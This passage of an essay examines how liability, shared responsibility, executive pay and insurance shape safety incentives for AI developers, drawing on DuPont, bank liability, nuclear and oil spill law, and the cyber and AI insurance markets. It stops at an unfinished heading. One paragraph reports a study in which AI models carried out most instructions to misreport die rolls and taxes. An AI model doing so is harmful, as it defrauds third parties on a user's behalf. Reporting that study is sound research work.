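Researchers know about the 1984 meeting because people fell ill, sued and won access to DuPont's files. If another chemical company had faced the same choice and installed an incinerator, there would probably have been no lawsuit or article about it. Studying only disasters makes it look as if companies ignore distant costs more often than they do.

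The same selection leaves out companies that polluted and were never caught, for which polluting was most profitable. The 11,000 late reports to the EPA suggest that many companies had kept quiet about risks, but they don't show how many had also refused a cheap precaution.

Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont partly because its wealth and reputation should have made it unusually careful. The case is therefore a good counterexample to the idea that such companies are safe from the temptation, but it can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. To do that, researchers would need to follow a whole group of companies that had learned of similar hazards at about the same time, including those that cleaned up and those nobody ever sued.

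## Do people take less care when responsibility is shared?

The heads of nine business units weighed DuPont's options together in 1984, so none of them would have taken all the blame. The economist Bengt Holmström showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that sharing of this kind can weaken care even among people who calculate correctly. He studied groups whose joint result is visible but whose individual efforts are not. Each member bears the full burden of his own effort but receives only a share of what it achieves. Because the shares add up to one, they cannot all equal the whole, so somebody has too little reason to make an effort however the group divides its gains or losses.

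Parties take less care when they share liability for damages. A party that owes a share *s* of the damages stops spending on precautions when another dollar would still prevent 1/*s* dollars of expected harm. Suppose four companies contribute to an AI system that could do $20 billion of harm. Each can run a check that costs $100 million and lowers the chance of harm by 1 percentage point, which prevents $200 million of expected harm. If each owes a quarter of the damages, running its check saves it only $50 million in expected damages, so all four skip it.

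Holmström's remedy is to set penalties that total more than the loss. If each company owed the full $20 billion, each would run its check, and the extra $60 billion would go to someone outside the group, such as the state. This works only if every company can pay $20 billion. A negligence rule is another remedy, because a company that ran its own check owes nothing, whatever the others did. But a court has to find out which companies ran their checks.

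So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He rejected both blaming whoever is at the top, who may have known little, and blaming everyone, which leaves each person with little blame. He would judge people by what they contributed, what they knew and whether they could have acted otherwise. He did not accept the excuse that somebody else would have done the same.

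### Selfish choices made through someone else

Holmström's team members respond only to money. Experiments can show whether sharing also weakens people's reluctance to harm others.

*Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments in which people repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Someone who hires a stingy agent keeps more money without having to refuse the recipient personally, and the agent can feel that he is only doing his job.

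Delegation also protects people from other people's anger. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, put participants in groups of four. One participant could give everybody 5 points, or give himself and a delegate 9 each and the other two 1 each. He could also let the delegate choose. The researchers then allowed punishment and used it to measure blame. When a delegate chose the unfair split, the punishment fell mainly on the delegate, and the wish to escape punishment was a strong motive for delegating. Because the delegate also gained from the unfair split, a person who wanted that result could hand over the choice and expect to get it.

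### When nobody's choice seems to matter

In a group, a person may also reason that the harm will happen anyway. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested this with real lives. They told 124 people that each could either take €10 and have a healthy mouse gassed, or take nothing and let it live for about two years. Another 128 people decided in groups of eight. If even one member of a group took the €10, all eight of its mice died. (A laboratory had bred the mice for research, found them unsuitable and would otherwise have killed them all, which participants learned only afterwards.)

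The share who chose to kill was 46.0 percent among people who decided alone and 58.6 percent among those in groups. Every group lost all its mice. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4 percent of the time, so the result is only suggestive. But Falk and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the test with a choice between €10 for oneself and €15 for a charity that helps children with cancer.

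A group member's refusal saved the mice only if the other seven refused too. With 41.4 percent refusing, the chance of that was 0.414^7, or about 0.2 percent. Most participants thought it was much higher, and a quarter put it above 35 percent. People who gave lower estimates were more likely to take the money. Participants gave their estimates just after choosing, so some may have adjusted them to justify what they had done. But outside observers of the charity experiment, who had nothing to justify, made similar predictions.

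When people in the charity experiment chose a second time, those in groups became more selfish, while those deciding alone did not change on average. In a version where group members chose one after another, almost nobody gave to the charity once someone earlier had taken the money. Falk and colleagues also estimated that about 14 percent of the people in the mouse groups would have refused to kill mice no matter what the others did.

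A group member who took the €10 judged the consequences correctly, since refusing would almost certainly have saved nothing. An AI company that expects its rival to release a dangerous system reasons in the same way. People at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its losses, also reasoned this way. Its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, later said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO", though he added that this was no excuse.

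The decision rule matters a great deal. In the experiment, any one person could cause the harm. If any one person could instead prevent it, as when every member of a safety committee can veto a release, nobody could call a refusal pointless. Members might still stay silent, hoping someone else would object.

### Vague instructions to a machine

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues asked people to roll a die ten times and report the results. Participants earned 1 cent for reporting a 1 and 6 cents for reporting a 6. Some reported for themselves, while others told a computer program how to report for them.

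| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | 95% |
| By telling the program what to report for each number | About 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the program | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

The first study had 597 participants. In a second study, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern as in the first.

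The vagueness of the instructions seems to explain more of the cheating than the use of a machine does. To cheat with explicit rules, a person had to write down that a 2 should become a 6, while a person using the dial only had to ask for profit. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for cheating, with no clear difference between instructions to people and to AI models. In a later experiment with a made-up tax that went to the Red Cross, participants told AI models to declare 82.9 percent of their income on average and people to declare 85.0 percent.

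The larger difference was in how often human and AI agents obeyed instructions to cheat as much as possible. Humans carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of them, although they lost money by refusing. Four AI models carried out about 60 percent in the tax experiment and 95 percent in the dice task. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and later ones may refuse more often. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of each user's instructions reduced cheating the most, while general reminders about honesty had a smaller effect.

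Employees sometimes refuse instructions, so a company that replaces them with AI agents may therefore lose a safeguard it never had to plan for. Setting the dial also resembles how senior managers often give orders. An executive who asks for a release by June without asking which tests the engineers will drop to meet the date has set a goal and left the method to others. This gives executives the same opportunity that the dial gave participants, though nobody has shown that they respond to it in the same way.

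### From cents to companies

All four studies changed one feature of a situation and held the rest fixed, which gives good evidence that delegation or group decisions caused the difference in behaviour. They do not show how large the effect would be in a company, where the stakes can be much higher. A participant who reported rolling ten sixes earned only 60 cents, while an honest one earned 35 cents on average. Higher stakes could make people less careful, because a larger bonus is more tempting, or more careful, because a larger harm is harder to ignore.

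Participants who chose to kill a mouse knew that it would soon die, whereas an executive who approves a risky release expects that nothing bad will happen, and will usually be right. None of the experiments combined a small chance of a very large harm with years of delay, and nobody could sue the participants. Promotion may also select for executives who are unusually comfortable with risk, or unusually careful.

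The experiments therefore support only the claim that people feel less bound to avoid harm when they can share the choice or hand it over. Whether companies cut safety spending when they share liability also depends on prices and contracts.

### Developers, deployers and the fee between them

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that supplies one AI model to several competing deployers, such as travel agencies whose chatbots may give customers bad legal advice. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety and then negotiates a fee with each deployer. The deployers add their own safety work and compete for customers. Tsoy's analysis covers everyday errors but not catastrophes.

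Each deployer's cost per unit sold is

*a* + *b* ÷ (*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*

where *n* is the developer's safety work and *k* is the deployer's own, both measured by the amount of training data. The exponent *ρ* is below 1 because the developer's general data suits the deployer's task less well, and *β* sets how fast errors fall as data grows. Safety work can reduce the accident costs in *b*. It cannot reduce *a*, which includes ordinary production costs.

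In the basic version, only deployers pay for accidents. The developer still spends on safety because deployers will pay more for a safer model, but it receives only part of the benefit. Suppose it charges by subscription and has half the bargaining power, *ρ* is 0.5, and the deployers also do some safety work. The developer then does about a quarter of the safety work that would maximise the industry's total profit. This is Holmström's problem in a supply chain. The deployers would gain by jointly paying for more safety work, but each negotiates alone.

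Tsoy then makes the developer liable too. The effect on safety spending depends on whether the law moves an existing cost or creates a new one. Safety spending rises and falls with the product of two numbers. The first is the most any customer would pay, which Tsoy sets at 1, minus the costs per unit that safety work cannot reduce, including the cost of running the AI model. The second is the accident cost that safety work can reduce. The figures below are invented.

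| Change in the law | Margin | Reducible accident cost | Product | Safety spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.020 | 0.0100 | As before |
| Half of the existing liability moves to the developer | 0.50 | 0.020 | 0.0100 | Unchanged |
| New liability, all of it reducible | 0.50 | 0.030 | 0.0150 | Rises |
| New liability, most of it unavoidable | 0.40 | 0.022 | 0.0088 | Falls |

When existing liability shifts from the deployer to the developer, the developer adds its expected damages to the fee. The deployer pays that much more in fees and that much less in damages, so neither firm's profit or safety spending changes. New liability increases safety spending if safety work can avoid enough of it. If most of it is unavoidable, it mainly raises the product's price. Sales then fall, so each improvement in safety prevents fewer accidents.

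Whom victims can sue can still matter. It doesn't in this version of the model because the developer and deployer bargain over the deployer's safety work as well as the fee, so the developer can insist on a minimum, and because both can pay what they owe. A start-up with no assets does not expect to pay large damages, so those damages don't affect what it will pay for the AI model. Letting victims sue a solvent developer instead creates a liability that nobody effectively bore before. Whom victims can sue also matters when a developer gives its AI model away, because it has no fee to raise. Neither company could pay for a $200 billion disaster, so no fee would reflect the full harm.

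### The case for making individuals pay

A company pays the damages, but people inside it make the decisions. An executive who owns 1 percent of the shares bears 1 percent of the loss to shareholders but keeps all of any bonus. *Keep the Future Human* proposes making executives personally liable, and some could go to prison under the Hawley–Murphy bill.

The best argument for personal liability is that the penalty only has to outweigh the individual's gain, which is tiny compared with the harm. A person also cannot split into two legal entities, as Johnson & Johnson did, or move a dangerous decision into a subsidiary. If the law names the responsible person in advance, a court does not have to work out afterwards which of the many people involved was responsible. The threat of prison also deters people who have no money to pay a fine.

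In the earlier example, the company with $30 billion releases its model early although this adds 2 percentage points to the chance of disaster. Now suppose that the executive who decides would get a $1 million bonus for releasing early, but would lose her entire $100 million fortune in a disaster. Releasing early adds $2 million to her expected loss, which is more than the bonus, so she refuses, although her whole fortune would cover only a two-thousandth of the damage.

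Her pay could easily reverse this result, since she would approve an early release that raised the value of her shares by $10 million. Personal liability also deters less when the penalty is delayed or uncertain. If she has an even chance of escaping the penalty and would not face it for eight years, her expected loss falls to about $0.47 million, less than the bonus. Liability deters many people more than this calculation implies, because they would give up more than their expected loss to avoid any chance of ruin. But it deters reliably only if the person's gain is small or comes late.

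### Bankers whose households had more or less to lose

American banking offers the best test, because the law changed how much personal wealth bankers could lose. Under common law, a husband took over most of his wife's movable property when they married, and his creditors could seize it. In the nineteenth century, states passed laws that let married women keep their property. A banker who married after such a law had less of his household's wealth at risk than one who had married before it.

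Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, compared banks in New England between 1867 and 1880. Banks whose managers had married after a law reduced their liability borrowed more relative to their capital, were slower to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were strongest where the law had reduced the banker's liability most, as we would expect if liability was the cause.

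The wedding date is a good basis for comparison because few bankers would have chosen it with bank failure in mind, though those who married later may still have differed in age or temperament. The banks were also small, so one person's caution could shape the whole loan book. At a company with thousands of engineers, a chief executive's fear of ruin has to influence many more people before it changes how a test is done.

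Under a rule known as double liability, shareholders in a failed U.S. national bank could lose their investment and also owe up to the face value of their shares. The rule lasted from the 1860s until the 1930s, and many states, but not all, applied it to the banks they chartered.

Economists have used those differences to compare banks:

- Esty, in *The Impact of Contingent Liability on Commercial Bank Risk Taking* (1998), found that banks under stricter liability held fewer risky assets. They were also less likely to add risk when their net worth fell, which is when limited liability makes gambling most attractive.
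- Grossman, in *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking* (2001), found less risk-taking under double liability in stable times but no such effect during widespread financial distress.
- Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, in *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (2021), compared about 4,200 similar banks in neighbouring states during the Great Depression. Banks with ordinary limited liability got into distress 29 percent more often.

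The studies reach different conclusions about crises, but together they indicate that owners with more to lose probably ran safer banks. Depositors and neighbours could watch those owners, who often lived in the same town. Shareholders in a large modern company have little influence over it. Shareholders in the City of Glasgow Bank had unlimited liability, and only 254 of the 1,819 remained solvent after it failed in 1878. Most of the shareholders had known nothing about the bad loans.

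Double liability also did little about long delays between profit and harm, because it fell on whoever held the shares near the time of failure. Under a 1913 federal law, shareholders were generally not liable if they sold more than 60 days before a national bank failed and didn't know that failure was coming. That is workable for a bank loan that goes bad in two years, but if a chemical causes illness after thirty years, most of the people who profited would already have sold their shares.

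### Taking the money out before the failure

Owners who can withdraw money early may prefer that the company fail, as George Akerlof and Paul Romer explained in *Looting* (1993). Suppose a bank is really worth $50 million, but weak accounting rules let its owners take out $80 million. They gain by taking the money and leaving creditors with the bankruptcy. They then care only about how much they can withdraw. To them, a loan that adds $1 million to this year's reported profit is worth making even if it will lose $10 million later, because someone else will bear that loss.

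Akerlof and Romer studied American savings and loan associations, which failed in large numbers in the 1980s. The government insured the deposits, so depositors had little reason to stop the owners from taking money out. Possible victims of an AI disaster cannot stop a developer from paying out its cash, because most of them don't know that they will ever have a claim. Limits on dividends would help preserve money for claims if they took effect before anyone sued.

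In *The Wages of Failure* (2010), Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann added up what the top five executives at each of two investment banks received from cash bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, the year both banks collapsed. The total was about $1.4 billion at Bear Stearns and $1 billion at Lehman Brothers. These sums were much larger than the value of the shares the executives had held at the start, so they came out well ahead despite losing large sums on paper when the banks failed.

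That corrects a common defence, that nobody whose own shares became nearly worthless had a reason to take excessive risk. It does not prove that pay caused the collapse. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2011) reports that banks whose chief executives' pay was more closely tied to the share price did no better in the crisis, and may have done worse. Chief executives also had not sold their shares in anticipation of the crisis. Many of them seem to have believed that their banks were safe, and a penalty does little to deter someone who does not see the danger.

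The results also show why giving executives shares is a poor substitute for liability. Owning shares makes executives think like shareholders, who have too little reason to prevent a disaster that their company cannot pay for.

### Deferred pay, clawbacks and named managers

A company can defer part of an executive's pay and cancel it if things go wrong. Under a clawback, it can also recover money it has already paid. Both allow time to learn more about the risk before the executive's gain is final, and deferral spares victims and regulators from trying to recover money after it has been paid.

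Bennett, Güntay and Unal's *Inside Debt, Bank Default Risk, and Performance during the Crisis* (2015) looked at pensions and deferred pay that executives could lose if their bank failed. Banks whose chief executives held more of these in 2006, relative to their shares, had a lower risk of default and performed better in the crisis. Cautious banks may have chosen to pay executives this way, so the link is weaker evidence than the study of New England weddings.

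Requiring banks to defer managers' pay can lead to less careful risk management. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) models a bank that responds to such a rule by changing the rest of a manager's contract. Delayed pay is worth less to the manager, so rewarding careful risk management costs the bank more, and the bank may choose to reward it less. In the model, moderate delays can still improve risk management, but very long delays always worsen it. This is a problem for latent harm, which calls for very long delays.

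British rules once made banks spread senior managers' bonuses over seven years. Regulators cut the period to four years in October 2025, partly to help British banks compete for staff. Under either rule, the people who ran DuPont's 1984 meeting would have received their full bonuses for that year well before the company made its first large payments over PFOA, 21 years after the meeting.

The effect of a clawback also depends on what triggers it. Since 2023, American listed companies have had to recover executives' bonuses if the company corrects its accounts and the bonuses turn out to have been too large. A disaster alone would not trigger this rule. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015) found that after companies voluntarily adopted clawbacks, managers relied less on accounting adjustments to raise reported profits and more on real changes to the business, such as cutting discretionary spending.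 If an AI company's clawback applied only to publicly reported incidents, it might likewise lead to fewer reports.

Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016, addresses the many-hands problem by requiring banks to tell regulators in writing what each senior manager is responsible for. After the financial crisis, a parliamentary commission had complained that senior bankers could escape blame by claiming ignorance or saying that a decision was collective. If a bank now breaks the rules, regulators can punish the manager responsible for the area where it happened, provided they show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Making a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail is a separate criminal offence, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

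A 2020 review by the Prudential Regulation Authority found that most firms thought the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which holds named managers responsible for specific parts of a firm, had improved behaviour. But firms have a reason to tell their regulator this. Few cases have led to penalties, which could mean that managers are taking more care or that regulators struggle to prove their cases. Because the regime covered all the large banks at once, there is no obvious group of similar banks to compare them with. The evidence that the regime helps decide who is responsible is stronger than the evidence that naming them prevents disasters.

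### Scapegoats, overcaution and insurance

Personal liability may fall on the wrong person. Wells Fargo, an American bank, dismissed about 5,300 employees for opening accounts without customers' permission as they tried to meet sales targets that managers set. Most of them lost their jobs before senior executives lost any pay over the scandal. Participants in Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment similarly punished whoever had made the final choice.

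Making named managers responsible in advance reduces the problem of shared responsibility but doesn't eliminate it. When the British bank TSB moved to a new computer system in 2018, many customers could not use their accounts for weeks. Regulators later fined the bank £48.65 million and its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. The penalty matched his role, since he was responsible for overseeing the supplier. But others at the bank had approved the timetable, and none of them paid a fine. An AI company could hold its head of safety responsible for a release without giving that person the power to stop it. A law that assigned this responsibility would also need to require that the person have that power.

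Defenders of limited liability worry more about overcaution. Suppose that early release would bring the public $8 billion in benefits, twice the expected harm of $4 billion. The release ought to go ahead, but the executive with $100 million compares her $1 million bonus with an expected loss of $2 million and refuses. She bears the risk to her own fortune and receives almost none of the public benefit. Capable people may also turn the job down, leaving it to those who are poorer, bolder or less aware of the danger. Naaraayanan and Nielsen (2021) found signs of this in India, where independent directors became more likely to leave risky companies after a reform increased their personal exposure.

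However, Koudijs and colleagues found no sign that weaker liability for bankers had increased investment in the surrounding counties, as it should have if fear of ruin had been preventing worthwhile loans. Lending in the 1870s differs greatly from AI research, where the public may gain far more from a risky project than the company does. A requirement to take reasonable steps, like the British one, reduces the danger of overcaution because a manager who has taken them is not liable even if disaster follows. It also means that managers are not personally liable for harm that no known precaution would have prevented, just as companies are not liable for such harm under negligence.

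Insurance can also shield people from personal liability. Most large companies buy cover for their directors and officers, so the shareholders pay the premium and the insurer pays the claim. Black, Cheffins and Klausner, in *Outside Director Liability* (2006), searched 25 years of cases and found only 13 in which outside directors of American public companies had paid damages or settlements themselves. Those 13 included cases against directors of Enron and WorldCom, which had committed two of the largest frauds in the country's history.

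Insurers could in theory restore the incentive to take care by charging reckless boards more, but the company would pay that premium too. Lin, Officer and Zou (2011) found that Canadian companies with more liability insurance for their directors and officers made acquisitions that investors liked less, which suggests that protected managers took less care with shareholders' money. To preserve the incentive, Britain's financial regulators forbid firms to pay an employee's fine or insure against it. A law that made AI executives personally liable would need a similar ban, and would have to stop companies from raising salaries to make up for the fines. Executives could still insure the cost of their legal defence, because an innocent executive without that insurance might settle a weak case.

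## Can anyone price and carry a catastrophic liability?

Insurers readily cover directors' mistakes because the claims are small relative to the insurers' own capital. Covering a $200 billion disaster poses two separate problems: setting a price for the risk and having the money to pay when the disaster comes.

If everyone agrees on the risk, setting a price is easy. In the earlier example, a 1 percent chance of $20 billion of harm gives a premium of $200 million. But the insurer must be able to pay the full $20 billion if the harm happens in the first year. If investors want an extra 5 percent a year for putting that money at risk, the policy costs another $1 billion a year. A government can borrow $20 billion quickly, but if it charged a tenth of the right premium, no competitor or shareholder would correct it.

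### How the Price-Anderson Act divides the bill

In the 1950s, American companies would not build nuclear reactors without protection from lawsuits, and insurers together could offer only $60 million of cover per plant. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government money and capped the combined liability of all parties at $560 million. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with payments from other reactor owners. In 2024, it extended the Act to 2065.

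| Layer | Current amount | Who pays | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $500 million per site | A pool of private insurers | After an accident, from cover the owner buys every year |
| Second | Up to about $166 million per reactor, or $15.8 billion from 95 reactors | All reactor owners, wherever the accident happens | After an accident, at about $25 million per reactor a year |
| Above about $16.3 billion | No fixed amount | Whoever Congress chooses | After Congress acts |

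At the yearly limit, the second layer would take almost seven years to collect. Congress may advance the money, but only if it votes to. The Act commits Congress to take "whatever action is determined to be necessary" to compensate the public for damages above the cap, but not to provide any particular sum.

After the most serious accidents, owners also give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove carelessness. No accident has yet reached the second layer. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after a reactor partly melted at Three Mile Island in 1979.

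### What the cap is worth

A free cap on reactor owners' liability is a subsidy equal to the expected harm above the cap. Economists have estimated this subsidy partly from the premiums insurers charge for smaller losses. The last column below shows how likely a $200 billion accident would have to be, per reactor per year, for each estimate to be right, assuming $184 billion of the harm falls above the cap.

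| Estimate | Subsidy per reactor per year | Implied chance of a $200 billion accident |
|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell (1990) | $21.7 million | 1 in 8,500 |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) | $2.3 million | 1 in 80,000 |
| Congressional Budget Office (2008) | $0.6 million | 1 in 300,000 |

The estimates are in dollars of different years, but that explains little of the gap. Heyes and Liston-Heyes corrected a mistake in the calculation of the first figure, which cut it by almost nine-tenths.

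The world's commercial reactors have had two accidents on this scale, at Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation. That rate, about one per 10,000 reactor-years, is close to the highest estimate. American plants differ from Chernobyl in design and from Fukushima in location, so their risk may be much lower, but two accidents are too few to tell by how much. After nearly seventy years of nuclear insurance, reasonable prices for the largest losses still differ by a factor of more than thirty.

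### Did owners make each other safer?

The second layer compensates victims better than it deters carelessness, because an owner with one reactor pays about 1 percent of the layer whether the accident was its own fault or someone else's. The owner has stronger reasons to be careful, because an accident destroys a reactor worth billions of dollars and stops the income from it.

Nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear plant owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and grades them. Chief executives learn each other's grades at a private meeting. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that covers damage to the plants themselves, has used the grades when setting its terms.

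Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) gives the most favourable account of this system. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that its managers were failing, and the chairman and president left in 1988. Other owners had put pressure on a careless company, which the threat of having to share its bill had not done. But INPO succeeded after the regulator had already closed the plant.

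American reactors ran at about 56 percent of capacity in 1980 and 88 percent in 2000, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. The NRC tightened its own rules over the same years, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from INPO or the insurers. Inspections have missed serious faults. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the reactor's six-inch steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The owner had persuaded the NRC to let it postpone the inspection that found the hole.

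### The oil spill cap that did not hold

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, a year after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. The Act required the owner of an offshore well to pay the whole cost of cleaning up a spill, but capped the owner's liability for other damage, such as fishermen's lost income, at $75 million. A fund could pay up to $1 billion more per spill. It was financed by a tax on each barrel of oil, which was the same for careful and careless companies.

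In 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed eleven workers, and BP's well leaked into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. By 2018, BP put its total cost at about $65 billion, more than 800 times the cap. The cap failed to limit the bill for several reasons:

- It did not apply to gross negligence or to breaches of federal safety rules. BP announced in 2010 that it would not rely on the cap, and a judge found it grossly negligent in 2014.
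- It did not cover clean-up costs, fines under the Clean Water Act or criminal penalties.
- The White House pressed BP to set aside $20 billion for claims within two months of the explosion, long before any trial.

BP had no significant outside insurance for the spill, but it could pay because it was one of the world's largest companies and could sell tens of billions of dollars in assets. At the time, insurers offered only $1 billion to $1.5 billion of liability cover for a single well, so a small company that caused the same spill would have left most of the victims' losses unpaid. Senators tried to raise the liability cap to $10 billion or abolish it. Opponents replied that only the largest companies could then afford to drill, and the bills failed.

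The largest corporations can therefore carry far more liability than the insurance market will cover. BP was still not careful enough, even though its liability was never really limited to the $75 million cap. One spill is not enough to tell whether its managers relied on the cap, misjudged the danger or ignored it.

### Why cyber insurers did so little for security

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff consider cyber insurance a better guide to AI insurance than nuclear insurance is. Nuclear insurers have a few dozen clients, all running similar machines, while cyber insurers cover many thousands of businesses against hackers and software failures. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff argue that cyber insurance did little to improve security and that AI insurance would probably meet the same obstacles.

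The first obstacle was that insurers lacked data on cyberattacks. A post on the Institute for Law & AI website explains that American companies had to report thefts of personal data but usually not ransomware, espionage or attacks that shut down their systems. Most companies didn't disclose those attacks voluntarily because they wanted to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Insurers therefore could not work out how often such attacks happened or what they cost, let alone which precautions prevented them.

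Insurers also relied on questionnaires that clients filled in themselves. An insurer that demanded expensive changes risked losing the client to a less demanding rival. Hackers changed their methods, so past claims were a poor guide to future ones. Schwarcz and Wolff found that the lawyers insurers hired after an attack often kept its causes secret.

Heavy losses eventually led cyber insurers to raise prices and begin requiring multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password. According to the ratings agency Fitch, claims and related costs on stand-alone American cyber policies rose to about 73 percent of premiums in 2020, from an average of about 42 percent over the previous five years. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making such security standards normal. The insurance broker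 Marsh McLennan later compared clients' questionnaires with their claims and found that securely configuring computers and software was more closely linked to avoiding attacks than multi-factor authentication was.

Insurers changed their approach because ransomware produced a stream of claims within months. A catastrophe that has never happened produces no claims, so this mechanism would help least with unprecedented catastrophes, which are the main concern here.

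Cyber insurers also struggle with losses that hit many clients at once. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost companies about $10 billion worldwide. Insurers refused to pay the drug company Merck $1.4 billion under its property policies, arguing that a Russian attack on Ukraine was an act of war. A New Jersey appeals court ruled against the insurers in 2023, and they settled the following year. In 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers. The analytics firm Parametrix estimated that this cost America's largest companies $5.4 billion, of which insurance covered 10 to 20 percent. A fault in a widely used AI model could also hit many companies at once.

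### Trout's reply, and terrorism and pandemics

Trout has published a reply to Schwarcz and Wolff. His framework treats cyber insurance as an especially hard case because it has many clients, small policies, fierce competition between insurers and inventive attackers. He argues that a mutual insuring a few AI developers, with billions of dollars at stake, would be more like nuclear insurance. He supports the comparison with case studies of how insurers priced cyber, pandemic, nuclear and terrorism risks.

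Insurers can manage some of the risk of terrorism without a long record of claims. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, which cost insurers more than $30 billion, specialists built models of the damage a given bomb would do at a given address. Nobody can calculate the chance of such an attack with much confidence, but an insurer that can estimate the damage can limit how many buildings it covers in one street. AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* describes how the US terrorism programme requires insurers to estimate their losses from set scenarios. An insurer covering AI risks could do the same for scenarios such as a model disabling a large cloud provider.

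Private insurers still could not carry the loss alone. Reinsurers withdrew after 2001, and Trout and colleagues write that the shortage of cover froze construction projects and grounded aircraft. They estimate that an AI disaster with only about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if insurers reacted the same way.

Under the terrorism insurance programme that Congress created in 2002, an insurer first bears losses equal to 20 percent of its yearly premiums for the types of insurance covered. Once the industry's losses pass $200 million, the government pays 80 percent of the rest, up to a total of $100 billion a year. FDD (2026), a Washington research institute, argues that this programme does not suit cyber risk, most of which is unrelated to terrorism, and calls for separate federal cyber reinsurance.

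With pandemics, insurers could set a price, but few customers bought cover. The Wimbledon tennis tournament was an exception, paying about $2 million a year for 17 years and collecting about $142 million when the 2020 event was cancelled because of COVID-19. Most businesses had no such cover, partly because American insurers had begun to exclude losses from viruses in 2006. The World Bank's pandemic bonds and related contracts paid out about $196 million in 2020, compared with losses in the trillions.

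These cases support Trout on pricing more than on payment. Insurers can reach a rough but usable price by studying scenarios. For the largest losses, they either excluded the risk or relied on someone else to pay.

### The AI insurance market in 2026

Ordinary business policies increasingly exclude AI. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that insurers including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators for permission to exclude it, and that regulators approved more than 80 percent of such requests. Some exclusions took effect in January 2026. W.R. Berkley's proposed wording excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business might lose its cover if a plaintiff merely mentions AI.

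Insurers may not apply every exclusion they are permitted to use. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG told regulators it had no plans to apply its exclusion yet. Businesses that do lose cover could become more or less careful. A solvent company that must pay for its own AI accidents has more reason to prevent them, but the victims of a company with few assets may get nothing.

The fullest survey of this market is *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen 2026), published in September by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Allen counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions during the year. A few specialist insurers offer AI cover. CFC added it explicitly to seven types of policy in June, and Munich Re covers the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it tested itself.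 But specialist policies are capped at $25 million to $50 million per client.

Allen relies on a 2025 study that assessed generative AI against nine standard tests of whether private insurers can cover a risk. Generative AI failed three because the largest possible loss is too big, the typical loss is too unpredictable, and clients know far more than insurers about how they use AI. (Allen's summary lists the frequency of losses instead of their typical size.) Losses from false or fabricated AI output have ranged from the 812 Canadian dollars that a chatbot's bad advice cost Air Canada to the $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to a deepfake.

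Two of the failed tests concern the price, and better information could help with them. According to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026), the broker Gallagher Re warned in June that insurers cannot examine the most advanced models when developers release them only to selected partners. Giving insurers' own testers access would address that, but it would not change the size of the largest loss or who could pay for it. Allen proposes a federal system for approving AI safeguards and shared data on incidents to help with pricing, and a government backstop like the terrorism programme to help pay for the largest losses.

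AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes using catastrophe bonds, because investors have far more money than insurers. The market for these bonds was worth a little over $50 billion in 2025, most of it tied to storms and earthquakes. Investors know a great deal about how often hurricanes reach Florida, but they would want a high return for bearing extreme AI risk, because nobody can measure it as well.

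Developers have little insurance. Allen reports that OpenAI is insured for up to roughly $300 million, which would cover about 0.15 percent of a $200 billion disaster. EconoFact says some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims. Semafor compares the shortage to the early years of cyber insurance, when insurers lost heavily and then adapted. They had time to adapt because no single loss ruined them.

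### What Anthropic told investors

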